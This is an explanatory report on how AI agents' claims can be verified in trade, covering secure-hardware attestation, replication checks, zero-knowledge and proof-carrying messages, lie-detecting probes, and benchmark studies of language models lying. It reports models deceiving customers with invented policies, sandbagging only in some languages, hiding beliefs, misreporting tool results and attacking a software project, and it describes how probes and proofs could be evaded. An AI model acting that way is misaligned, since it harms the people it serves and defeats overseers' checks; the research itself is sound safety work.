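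These attacks matter most when the seller owns the machine, because the owner has unlimited physical access and is the party the hardware is supposed to restrain. They are harder for a seller who rents a machine in a guarded data centre. The buyer then has to trust the cloud company, as Jin and colleagues trust Amazon, which would not reassure a buyer dealing with one of Amazon's own agents. Buyers can reject versions of the system software with known flaws, because the measurement covers that software too. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same check on hardware from several makers, so that each buyer can choose which to believe, but one compromised device is then enough to leak the private data.

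Even undamaged hardware depends on cryptography. A signature is convincing only because nobody can work out the secret key from the public one in a reasonable time. Anyone who could do so could forge attestations without touching the hardware.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), published on December 5, 2026, announced that while testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods approved by the US standards agency NIST. Both companies intend to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

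The statement names no algorithm and does not mention signatures, attestation or secure hardware, so it neither shows nor rules out that attestations can now be forged. Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype with older cryptography, but they note that a real system could use post-quantum methods. Software is fairly easy to update, but a signing method built into a chip may not be. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. That warning would apply to a processor that can sign only with a weak method.

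### Checking without secure hardware

A buyer that distrusts the hardware could repeat the computation. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the prompt and the tokens before it. The choice usually involves random numbers, but two copies of the model produce identical replies to the same prompt if they use the same random seed, settings, software and type of processor.

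*Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) uses this property to check a reply without regenerating all of it. The checker runs its own copy of the model on the prompt and the first part of the reply, then compares the next few tokens of output with the seller's. In their test, a 792-token reply took 32.13 seconds to generate, while checking the last 50 tokens took 2.59 seconds, about one-twelfth as long.

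How much checking is enough depends on the kind of cheating. If a seller secretly used a cheaper model for the whole reply, checking one short segment will probably expose it. A seller that inserted one harmful sentence into a genuine reply is harder to catch. Suppose a reply has *k* segments, of which *f* are false, and *n* checkers each choose *r* segments at random. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the chance that at least one checker finds a false segment is

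1 − [C(*k* − *f*, *r*) / C(*k*, *r*)]^*n*.

The fraction in brackets is the chance that a single checker misses every false segment. If two of 20 segments are false, a single checker that tests one segment has a 10% chance of finding a false one. Five checkers that test four segments each have, together, about a 90% chance. But they test 20 segments in total, which is as much work as regenerating the whole reply once, and that would have found the false segments for certain. The advantage of spreading the work is that no single checker has to do all of it or be trusted by everyone.

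The method suits agents that share the same equipment better than it suits strangers on an open market. Chong and colleagues require identical hardware and software, because tiny differences in rounding can change a token and then everything after it. The checker also needs the model and the full prompt, which many sellers would refuse to hand over.

Blockchains use agreement among independent machines as their kernel. As Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a group of computers runs the same program and agrees on the result, so nobody has to trust any single computer or the maker of its processor. Blockchains do not keep data secret by default, and the cost grows with the number of machines, so running a large language model on 20 machines would mean paying for the same reply 20 times. The agreement is also worthless if one operator controls most of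 the machines under false identities, known as Sybil identities. A cheaper version accepts the seller's result unless a checker disputes it within a set time, and takes the seller's bond if the checker is right.

In a zero-knowledge proof, the seller proves mathematically that a particular program, run on a particular input, gave the stated output. This requires no special hardware, and the buyer can check the proof without rerunning the program or seeing the seller's private data. Allen and colleagues note that checking typically takes far less computation than a second run.

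Producing the proof takes most of the computation. Existing systems need the program's work written as a large set of additions and multiplications, and some of a language model's operations are hard to express that way. In 2025, Chong and colleagues judged such proofs computationally infeasible for large models, which perform billions or trillions of operations per reply. Schnabl and colleagues described the method as orders of magnitude slower than secure hardware. For now, zero-knowledge proofs suit a small negotiating program much better than the neural network behind it.

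### What a code hash leaves out

All these methods can establish that a known program produced a given result, but not that the program is honest. A buyer can read DupocBot's code to see what it will do, but can't read a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the same way. A hash of the weights proves only that they haven't changed.

The behaviour also depends on more than the weights. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that the same model can respond differently to the same input, and that two agents built on it can behave differently in context. They conclude that a credential which verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. For example, an operator could give a well-tested model the instruction "serve every buyer honestly until a contract is worth more than $1,000" without changing the model's hash. In Proof-of-Guardrail,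 this instruction would be part of the private agent, which the hardware does not measure.

Nguyen and Husain include a hash of the agent's instructions. The hash would reveal that the instructions had changed but not their contents, so someone the buyer trusts has to have read them. Tools and stored memories raise the same problem, because an agent may receive a new instruction from a web page or an earlier conversation. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, about half of the attacks hidden in data that agents read succeeded, with or without their system.

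A hash is still useful as a link to other evidence. If a trusted examiner has tested a model, attestation can show that the seller is running that model and not a less honest substitute. Every update, even a harmless one, changes the hash, so an honest seller that improves its agent has to have it tested again.

### Binding a test result to a running model

Schnabl and colleagues built a system that makes this link automatically. It addresses a common dispute in which an AI company does not want to hand over its weights and its auditor does not want to reveal the test questions, because the company could train its model on them. Both send encrypted files to a trusted execution environment, which runs the test and publishes a signed document linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the score.

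When a customer later uses the model, a second trusted execution environment retrieves this document from a public log. It hashes the model the company supplied and stops if the hash does not match. Otherwise, it answers the customer's request and signs a statement linking the model, the score, the request and the reply. The customer can keep the statement and show it to a regulator if the reply exposes a fault in the audit.

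The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model, on Amazon hardware without graphics processors (GPUs). Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 inside the trusted execution environment, $2.61 on a similar machine without it, and $0.12 on a GPU. Running without a GPU multiplied the cost by about 21.7, and the trusted execution environment multiplied it by a further 2.2. The prototype was also about 100 times slower than the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with secure GPUs to cost as little as five times the normal cost.

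The system can certify that a small model is a compressed copy of a larger one, so a company can have the small one audited and then deploy the large one. But the two do not behave identically. On a general knowledge exam, the compressed model in the trusted execution environment answered 51.4% of questions correctly, while the uncompressed model on the GPU answered 58.9%. The buyer has to assume that an audit result for the small model also holds for the large one.

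The same machinery could certify a score on an honesty test such as MASK. The score would be genuine, but its value as evidence would depend on whether the model behaves the same way when it is not being tested. For example, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a model to underperform on maths questions in English and to answer normally in other languages. An attested maths exam in French would not detect the underperformance. Similarly, an honesty test with only small temptations to lie would miss a model that lies only when the temptation is large.

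### Can readings of a model's internal state certify honesty?

An auditor with access to a model's weights can examine its internal computation as well as its answers. As a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations, and a small classifier called a probe can learn to tell from them whether the model is lying. In principle, the audit code could run a probe inside the trusted execution environment, so the seller could prove the result without revealing the model's weights. That result would be a better certificate than questionnaire answers if the probe could detect lies that sound just like the truth.

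Testing a lie detector requires known lies, which are hard to obtain. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A false statement does not prove deception, because the model may believe it or may simply have learned to repeat it.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to solve this by training 13 models to hide something they demonstrably believed. One believed the user was a woman. It chose feminine word endings when asked to translate a diary entry into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. Its written reasoning, which the user does not normally see, confirmed that it knew it was concealing the belief.

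Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors and measured their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies they caught and the share of truthful statements they correctly passed. Guessing gives 0.5. When ordinary models lied because a prompt told them to, the detectors had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On models trained to lie, the three detectors based on activations or on the probabilities of different answers fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The fourth, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed that they were lying. They concluded in June 2026 that current detectors could not support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

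Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reported a much stronger result in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the model's last reply contradicted something already established. Their most powerful probe read activations from several layers and many tokens at once, whereas simpler probes read a single point.

They then tested the probe on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. The researchers removed the written reasoning, so the conversations had the same structure and no reader could have told which model was which. Given one lie and one truthful denial, the probe ranked the lie as more suspicious 99.5% of the time. With a fixed threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the truthful denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes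 are highly effective in the setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective. The earlier failure therefore seems to have been at least partly due to the probes rather than a lack of information in the activations.

If these error rates held for trading agents, an attested probe result would be valuable for small deals. In the $100 market with equal numbers of honest sellers and deceivers, 97% of honest sellers and 6% of deceivers would pass. About 94% of the sellers that passed would be honest, well above the two thirds that a buyer needs. But if a contract allowed a $5,000 theft, the deceivers that passed would cost the buyer an average of about $290 per contract. A deceiver would gain $300 on average by taking the test, so a $10 inspection fee would not deter it.

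Results would probably be worse in a market, where a deceiver's operator might train a model to defeat the probe. The researchers made the lying models themselves and did not train them to do this. Cooney and colleagues call training against the detector an important next step for their own tests. An operator could also produce many slightly different versions of a model and submit them until one passed. Keeping the probe secret, as Schnabl's system allows for test questions, would make this harder, and publishing failed audits would help expose it. But each result would still give the operator some information about what the probe accepts.

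Even an unbeatable probe of this kind would cover only part of honesty. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to detect statements that the model believes to be false, so a seller that misled buyers only by omission would pass. An agent that sincerely promised to deliver and later gave in to a temptation it had not foreseen would also pass, since it was not lying when it made the promise. Cooney and colleagues note that a model could have harmful goals without being aware enough of them to report them honestly. An attested probe result for such an agent could be correct about everything it had said so far and still poorly predict what it would do next.

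## Prototypes that prove single claims in a message

A buyer may need to know only that one statement is true, such as that a service passed a test or that a manager approved a refund, and not whether the seller's agent is honest in general. If the agent can prove the statement, the buyer doesn't have to trust the agent about it. Being able to prove statements also changes what a buyer can infer when an agent stays silent.

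### What silence reveals

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller cannot lie on the label but may leave it blank or write something vague. If the seller writes "at least six", buyers should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the label is blank, they should expect none. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

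Economists call this argument unravelling. Suppose four kinds of seller are equally common, with services worth $50, $70, $120 and $160. Buyers pay what they expect a service to be worth, and proof is free. If every seller stayed silent, each would get the average, $100, so the $160 seller does better by proving its quality. The remaining three services are worth $80 on average, so the $120 seller proves its quality too. The price for silent sellers then falls to $60, so the $70 seller also proves its quality. Only the worst seller gains nothing from proof, and buyers pay it $50.

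In Akerlof's market for lemons, the best sellers leave because buyers can't judge quality. When sellers can prove their quality, the best ones stay and the bad ones can't pass as good. This works even if the sellers aren't honest, because each one discloses only to get a better price.

Grossman assumes that stating and checking a claim costs almost nothing. If proof costs $30, the two best sellers still prove their quality and keep $130 and $90. The $70 seller would keep only $40 after paying for proof, so it stays silent, and buyers pay $60 to each of the two silent sellers. If proof costs $90, even the best seller would keep only $70, so nobody proves anything and each of the four gets $100.

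The argument also fails if buyers can't tell whether a silent seller has something to hide. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can conceal data but not falsify it. If the buyer can detect that data is missing, the salesman does best to reveal everything. In another version of the model, he reports the most favourable data and withholds the rest.

For example, suppose there are three sellers at each of the four quality levels. At each level, two have a conclusive test result they can show for free, and the third has never taken the test. The four tested sellers with services worth $120 or $160 show their results. The other eight stay silent, four because they have no result and four because their result is bad. Their services are worth $80 on average, so buyers pay them $80. A seller that hides a bad result for a $50 service gains $30, while an untested seller with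 a $160 service loses $80.

Buyers also have to know what to ask about. In *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014) modeled a single seller and found that disclosure becomes less likely as more consumers are unaware that a product could be harmful.

When quality is impractical to prove, Grossman suggests a warranty against something easy to observe. A seller who cannot easily prove that a car is well built can promise to pay if it breaks down, which works like the bonds discussed earlier. For other claims, engineers have tried to make proofs practical enough for agents to attach to ordinary messages.

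### Records that the agent cannot write

A digital signature takes little computation, but it proves only who sent a message. In an example from *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order. The requesting agent states that Alice approved refunds of up to $200, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from a particular website. If it signs the message with its own key, the receiver knows who made these statements but not whether they are true. They might be false even if the agent's owner is honest, because language models sometimes report tool results that never occurred, and a malicious web page can contain instructions that take over an agent.

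Ghosh's system, Proof-Carrying Messages, gives the signing keys to a separate service, called the signer, which the agent cannot control:

1. Before the agent uses a tool, it sends the request to the signer. The signer allows or refuses it, or asks a named person to decide.
2. A separate program, the executor, runs the tool and reports the result to the signer, which adds it to a log that the agent cannot write to.
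3. When the agent sends a message, it attaches the log records that support each claim, and the signer signs the whole message.
4. The receiver checks the signature, checks that the records belong to the log, and checks that they establish exactly what the agent claims.

The signer hashes the log's records, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, which it signs. Changing any record would change that final hash, which makes tampering visible. To show that one record belongs to a log of a million, the agent needs to supply only 20 other hashes. The log stores a keyed hash of each tool request instead of the request's details, so the agent can reveal the details of one request and keep the rest private.

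The receiver marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. If the agent ran a tool itself, the signer labels the result as the agent's own report, and a claim supported only by such a report stays unproven. A claim fails if its evidence contradicts it or doesn't pass verification.

The first version covers four kinds of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a named person approved a request, that the agent reached a certain website, and that it wrote a certain file. A genuine record may still not support the claim. A programmer can write a test command that reports success whether or not the tests pass, so the receiver accepts only simple commands from a fixed list of test programs. Agents also choose the names of their own requests. An agent could make a harmless request to read a file, name the request "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and then cite her approval as permission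 for a refund. An early draft accepted this, but the receiver now traces the approval back to the request Alice answered.

### How the system performed against 712 lies

Ghosh tested the system on 926 messages from real runs of the software, in which tests ran, programs fetched web pages and people approved requests. Of these messages, 712 contained lies of 16 types, including invented events, failures reported as successes, edited records, evidence from another agent's work, replayed messages and expired permissions. Ghosh labelled each message according to what had actually happened, and also modelled what receivers would accept under other protocols:

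| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted (of 712) | Honest messages accepted (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain Agent2Agent) | 712 | 83 |
| The sender's signature, with protection against replays | 682 | 83 |
| Receipts showing that records are in a trusted log | 550 | 83 |
| Signed permissions for payments | 504 | 67 |
| Signatures, receipts and permissions together | 365 | 67 |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | 10 | 69 |

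A combination of three existing methods still let through about half of the lies, because none of them has a rule that ties a claim about an event to a record written by someone other than the agent. Proof-Carrying Messages rejected 626 lies and marked another 76 as unproven. It also marked 12 honest messages as unproven, because they cited genuine approvals without asking the receiver to check that the approvals covered the requests. It rejected two honest messages because the website had answered "page not found", which the system recorded as a failure to reach the site.

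All ten accepted lies relied on outdated evidence. In five, the agent cited a passing test run, although the tests had failed after a later code change. In the other five, the agent cited the first version of a file it had since overwritten. A receiver can refuse old evidence, and Ghosh has designed a future version in which the agent must also disclose every later record from the same session.

The system missed two targets that Ghosh had set. It was meant to accept no lies but accepted 23 of 687 in the first run, and it was meant to prove at least 99% of well-supported honest claims but proved 97.4%. In some of the accepted lies, an agent used Alice's approval of a $5 refund to support a request for $50. Ghosh then tightened the rules and repeated the test with more messages. The final score therefore shows that the system stops the attacks its designer knew about, but it is weaker evidence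 about attacks that nobody has tried. The comparison with other protocols also somewhat favours the new system, because most of them serve different purposes and Ghosh modelled them from their specifications without running their software.

A receiver can verify a message with one claim in about a millisecond, but the sender has to wait about a second for the signer to update the log. The message takes up about 4 to 6 kilobytes, around 7 to 13 times as much as the same request without proof.

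A larger problem is that the design assumes the signer is honest. That suits a company that wants to limit the damage if one of its own agents misbehaves, but strangers cannot rely on that assumption. A deceptive seller that operated its own signer could record tests that never ran, and its messages would pass every check. Receivers choose which signers to trust, so the buyer in the $100 market would have to require an independent signer, or one inside secure hardware that signs a statement of which code it runs. In the current version, one key signs the messages, the permissions and the log, so anyone who stole it could forge all three.

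### Agents that rent their model

Many agents are small programs that send prompts to a model on an AI company's servers and act on the replies. The operator running the program can change a reply before passing it on, or write one and attribute it to the model. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

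Grigor and colleagues' system, Verifiable Execution Traces (VET), starts from a public document that lists the agent's model and tools and states how to check the output of each. A hash of this document serves as the agent's identity. With each decision, the operator supplies proofs for the steps that led to it. The researchers proved that if the proof method for every component is reliable, the combined proof is too. But an attacker who can fool any one of the methods may be able to forge part of the trace.

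The prototype uses a method called a Web Proof to prove what the model replied. Normally, a program sets up its encrypted connection to a secure website by itself. In a Web Proof, the operator and an independent notary handle the program's side of the connection together, and neither can complete it alone. Only the operator can read the messages. The notary signs a commitment, a short value that fixes the contents of the exchange without revealing them. The operator can then show a buyer the model's reply while hiding the operator's password and confidential instructions. The AI company does not have to change its servers.

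Grigor and colleagues report that with this, calls usually take less than three times as long. With GPT-4o, a reply took 2.2 seconds without a proof and 3.3 seconds with one. By the 32nd message of a conversation, a reply with a proof took 7.3 seconds, because each request repeats the whole conversation. The slowdown was worst for a small, fast model from Mistral, which took nearly eight times as long by that point. For comparison, Grigor and colleagues cite about 15 seconds for a zero-knowledge proof of a network with only 61,000 parameters, and about 3 seconds for a notarised call to a model with 8 billion parameters.

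Routing requests through a trusted execution environment added less overhead, at most about 20%. But the environment handles messages unencrypted, so a flaw in it could expose them. Grigor and colleagues combined both methods in VeriTrade, a trading agent that gets public market data through the trusted execution environment and decisions from Claude Haiku 4.5 through Web Proofs. A decision with proof took 5.8 seconds on average, which matters little to an agent that trades occasionally.

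A valid trace shows that the listed service gave the reply, but not that the reply is correct. The method also assumes that the AI company and the notary are honest. If the company secretly substituted a cheaper model, or the notary helped the operator cheat, the proof would still pass.

The operator can also choose which genuine replies to publish. If the trading agent recommends the operator's favourite coin in 5% of runs, an operator that ran it 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one such recommendation, which it could publish with a valid proof. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the reuse of old proofs, and suggest adding trusted timestamps or public random numbers to show that a proof is fresh.

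### Proving facts about private records

Some facts are in records that an agent cannot show to anyone. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* gives the example of a manufacturer whose agent is looking for a new supplier. A supplier's agent claims that its product meets the specification, that its carbon footprint is low and that the company is financially stable. The supporting records are confidential, and the two companies have never dealt with each other. Human auditors can check the claims, but they are too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate constantly.

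The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) announced its launch on November 9, 2026. It has a £2.4 million research grant from *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50 million run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme funds research and tools that help AI agents coordinate securely, and runs open competitions to test how well agents do this when others try to undermine them.

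Someone can use hashes to prove a fact about a number without revealing the number. Suppose an independent laboratory scores the supplier's process at 83 out of 100, and the supplier wants to prove that the score was at least 70.

1. The laboratory picks a random number, hashes it 83 times in a row, and signs the result. It gives the supplier the random number and the signed result.
2. The supplier hashes the random number 13 times and sends the buyer what it gets, together with the laboratory's signed result.
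3. The buyer hashes the supplier's value another 70 times. Since 13 + 70 = 83, it arrives at the result that the laboratory signed.

The supplier could not do this for a score of 90, because it would need a value that becomes the laboratory's random number after seven hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse a hash. The buyer cannot tell how many times the supplier hashed the number before sending it, so it learns only that the score is at least 70.

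Zero-knowledge proofs extend this idea from a single threshold to whole calculations. The supplier's electricity meters could sign their readings, and the supplier could prove that an agreed formula, applied to the signed readings, gives less than 2 kg of carbon dioxide per part. The buyer would see neither the readings nor the number of parts.

Such calculations are tiny compared with those of a language model, so the proofs can be cheap. Man and Kleppmann (2026), in *Emission Impossible*, designed a system that lets a data centre prove to each customer that its reported emissions are accurate. They estimate that a data centre with a million customers would pay $150 a month, plus one cent for each customer who requests a report. A customer can check the proof in less than a second. More complicated claims are harder to prove. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Claims* (2026), which deals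 with bids for manufacturing work, producing proofs still takes too much time and technical effort for many routine bids that need a fast answer.

CCTI's central hypothesis, which its research is meant to explore, is that agents could use cryptographic proofs to reach agreements that people, or agents without cryptography, would not. The unravelling argument gives some reason to expect this. If proving quality costs a seller $30 because it exposes trade secrets, the $70 seller in the earlier example stays silent. If a zero-knowledge proof reduces that cost to $1, the seller keeps $69 by proving its quality, which is more than the $60 it would get by staying silent. But the proofs can make a deal possible only if confidential records were what prevented it.

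The reasoning in Grossman's apple example also applies if the supplier can choose which threshold to prove. The buyer should then read "at least 70" as "exactly 70", because a supplier with a higher score would have proved more. A supplier that scored 83 therefore has reason to prove "at least 83", which reveals the score it wanted to hide. The buyer can prevent this by setting the same threshold for every supplier and ignoring proof of anything higher.

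### True proofs from a deceiver

Cryptography can show that nobody changed a record after it was signed, but the record may have been false from the start. *Verifiable Sustainability in Data Centers* (2023) warns that operators, their tenants and outside attackers could all forge or misreport carbon data. A meter that signs its own readings makes this harder, but a supplier with two production lines could connect the meter to only one. The proof would then be valid, but the carbon figure would be much too low. Somebody has to inspect the factory, so the buyer still relies on an inspector's honesty, though perhaps only once a year instead of for every deal.

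A deceiver can also mislead with accurate records by choosing which ones to show. Suppose a worthless service passes a certain test 10% of the time by luck. A seller that runs the test 30 times has a 96% chance of passing at least once, and can prove that it passed. Ghosh's planned rule about later records might not expose this, because the failures may have come before the pass or in another session. The buyer can see from the log that other records exist, but most of them have nothing to do with the test, so withholding them is not suspicious, as it would have to be for Milgrom's argument to apply. The buyer would do better to choose the test and require the result of the first attempt.

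Intentions are even harder to prove, because they leave no record for a signer or a meter to capture. A seller that plans to take the $100 and deliver nothing can still prove that its software passed every test and that it has money in the bank. CCTI also calls for agents to be able to prove their reasoning. A proof like those in VET could show that a particular model wrote "I will deliver on Friday" after weighing the costs, but the operator could still cancel the delivery on Thursday.

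## Experiments in which language-model agents can only talk

Agents that cannot prove what they intend to do can still say it. In theory, others have no reason to believe a self-interested agent when it would benefit from lying. But language models learn from human text, and developers train many of them to be truthful, so they might sometimes tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. Researchers have tested this mainly in cheap-talk games.

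### False statements about a choice already made

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested 18 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, without telling any of them to deceive. In the main version, a model played Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two players' choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a model gains if its opponent guesses its choice wrongly. The model chose option A or B and then wrote a message to the other player, who had yet to choose. Each model played this version and each of four variations 144 times, and Taylor and Bergen counted how often its message named the option it had not chosen.

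All 18 models misreported their choice in at least some versions. Eleven misreported it significantly more often in Matching Pennies than in a game where every payoff was zero. Eleven also misreported it more often when the opponent had yet to choose than when the opponent had already chosen and a lie could not influence it. Random errors would not depend on the incentives in this way.

The highest rate of misreporting in Matching Pennies was about 50%. A player that misreports half the time gives its opponent no information, as theory predicts for perfectly rational players. Taylor and Bergen say they would need much stronger evidence to conclude that the models reasoned this way. Models with lower rates were honest more often than was in their interest. A model that misreported 20% of the time would lose 80% of its games to an opponent that simply believed it.

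In a stag hunt, the models promised the cooperative option but chose the safe one in 244 trials, and promised the safe option but chose the cooperative one in only 66. Aumann thought a listener should ignore this kind of promise to cooperate. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models may have chosen the safe option as protection against a partner who might not cooperate.

Models that did better on two reasoning tests also tended to vary their lying more with the incentives. Two models trained to reason at length misreported much more often in Matching Pennies than sibling models without that training. The siblings also differ in other ways, so this does not prove that reasoning causes lying. Adding the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced lying in eight of the 18 models. It eliminated lying in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B still lied at a fairly high rate.

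### Lying about a fact the agent knows

A model that misreports its own choice has the correct answer available, but a false statement in business may be an honest mistake. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduced KnownLieBench, a test designed to distinguish lies from such mistakes. A language model acts as a customer-service agent that can read the company's policy and the customer's record. Before the conversation, it answers a neutral question, such as whether this customer is entitled to a refund to the original payment method. The test counts lies only when the customer has a valid claim and the model has confirmed this in its answer.

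The model then deals with the customer, played by another language model, under one of three sets of instructions. The first gives it a private business goal, such as keeping refund money in the company, and does not mention lying. The second tells it to deny the claim and give a false explanation. The third, a control, gives it no conflicting incentive. The researchers ran 18 models through 112 cases on matters such as airline refunds, security deposits and debt collection. They ran each case with customers who started with low, medium or high trust in the agent, for a total of 18,144 conversations.

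With only the business goal, the models lied in about a quarter of the valid claims on average. When instructed to lie, they did so in about 69%. The averages conceal large differences between models, as these examples show. The ranges cover the three levels of customer trust:

| Model | Lies with only a business goal | Lies when instructed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0–2% | 0–2% |
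| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 13–24% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3–5% | 83–84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–16% | 86–88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47–50% | 94–98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52–54% | 86–87% |

Most of the lies involved an invented rule. In one example, the agent denied a refund by citing a nonexistent policy on opened packages. Outside debt collection, false policies appeared in 82% to 96% of lies. Training a model on its more honest replies significantly reduced lying under the business goal.

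The zeros in the table are encouraging, but they come from at most 192 conversations per model. Even if these were independent, a model that lied in 1.5% of such cases would have about a 5% chance of producing no lies. The test also uses ordinary consumer disputes, so it does not show what the models would do for a much larger gain.

Asking a model about its values does not settle that question either. During a UK AI Security Institute test, one model attacked a real software project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked again in simulations, even where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

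### Whether the listener notices

In KnownLieBench, customers with low initial trust detected 72% of the lies told by the 11 models that lied most under the business goal, while customers with high initial trust detected 32%. About 18% of lies to low-trust customers achieved their purpose undetected, compared with about 58% of lies to high-trust customers. The models lied in about 38% of valid claims regardless of the customer's trust. Low-trust customers therefore lost about 7% of valid claims to undetected lies, and high-trust customers lost about 22%.

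These customers could all check what the agent told them against the policy and their own record, and the researchers had designed the trusting ones to check less often. The result shows how much checking helps, but it is weak evidence about whether an agent can recognise a lie from the conversation alone.

Players in the game *Among Us* depend much more on conversation. A few are secretly impostors, who try to kill the others, called crewmates, without being caught. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk and then vote on whether to eject a player. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games with four to eight players, all controlled by Llama 3.2.

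Impostors won more often than crews. Crews that ejected more players were more likely to win. The number of discussions and the length of the messages made almost no difference, and discussion helped only when it led to a vote against somebody.

Milkowski and Weninger used another language model, Gemini, to classify the players' statements. Of those it labelled deceptive, 91.2% were equivocations, meaning vague or noncommittal remarks that mislead without stating a falsehood. Another 2.2% were outright falsehoods, and 0.7% concealed relevant facts. Gemini could not classify the rest. None of these kinds of deception reliably predicted which side would win.

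A listener who watched only for false statements would therefore have missed nearly all the deception. Vagueness was also a poor warning sign, because equivocation was the most common category for both impostors and crewmates. Factual assertions, such as denials and alibis, were informative but rare, making up 1.7% of impostors' statements and 0.5% of crewmates'. In a game with one impostor among seven players, hearing one such assertion should raise the chance that the speaker is the impostor from 14% to about 36%.

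Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. The explanation may be simpler, since every ejection requires a meeting and more meetings produce more statements of every kind. The labels are also uncertain, because two people labeling a sample of 50 statements agreed on the type of deception only 73% of the time, although Gemini agreed with the human labels 86% of the time. All the players used the same model, and a stronger one might be better at lying or at detecting lies.

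### Comparing announcements with actions

An announcement about a future action is easier to check, because everyone can see what the agent does next. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) compares announcements with actions in a game with 20 agents, all running GPT-5-mini. Each agent builds industry and military forces and may attack its neighbours. Industry and armies use up a shared natural resource, and everybody loses if it runs out. The agents wrongly believe that green production can restore the resource. Each turn, an agent can tell its neighbours whom it will attack next turn, or that it will attack nobody.

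Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 announcements with the actions that followed. They found that 44% of announcements were false when the instructions did not mention lying, and 65% were false when the instructions permitted it. Most false announcements were bluffs, in which an agent threatened an attack and did not carry it out, or diversions, in which it named one target and attacked another. Permission to lie raised the share of diversions from 17% to 34%.

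Agents rarely promised peace and then attacked. Such betrayals made up 0.4% to 2% of all announcements, including those that didn't promise peace. If one announcement in ten promised peace, a 2% rate would mean that agents broke a fifth of their peace promises. A neighbour deciding whether to lower its defences would need to know what share of peace promises agents broke.

The 44% may also include agents that changed their plans when the situation changed. Such agents broke their word but did not necessarily lie when they gave it.

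Even these unreliable announcements helped to preserve the resource, which ran out in 40% of games without announcements and in 7% of games with them. But they did not make the agents safer from each other. The average number of attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per game, and the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%. Bhandary and colleagues conclude that the announcements reorganised the conflict without reducing it.

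### Evidence that talk helps

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) found that talk had a more favourable effect. The study tested the small open models Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. Two copies of the same model played a game for ten rounds, without knowing when it would end. In half the pairs, each agent sent the other one sentence before every round. The study covered 19,200 pairs and four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt, Snowdrift and Harmony. In Snowdrift, each player would rather leave the work to the other, but both do worst if nobody does it. In Harmony, cooperating is best whatever the other player does.

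Without messages, agents switched between their two options in 63.8% of the rounds where they could, compared with 18.9% with messages. Each game appeared in six settings, such as business or international relations, which gave 96 combinations of model, game and setting. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of these combinations and increased it in five, all of which presented the game as a social or team situation.

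The agents also cooperated more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents cooperated in 72% of rounds, up from 42%, and both defected in 8%, down from 25%. The average payoff rose from 2.34 to 2.74 (full cooperation would have earned 3). Payoffs also rose in the other three games.

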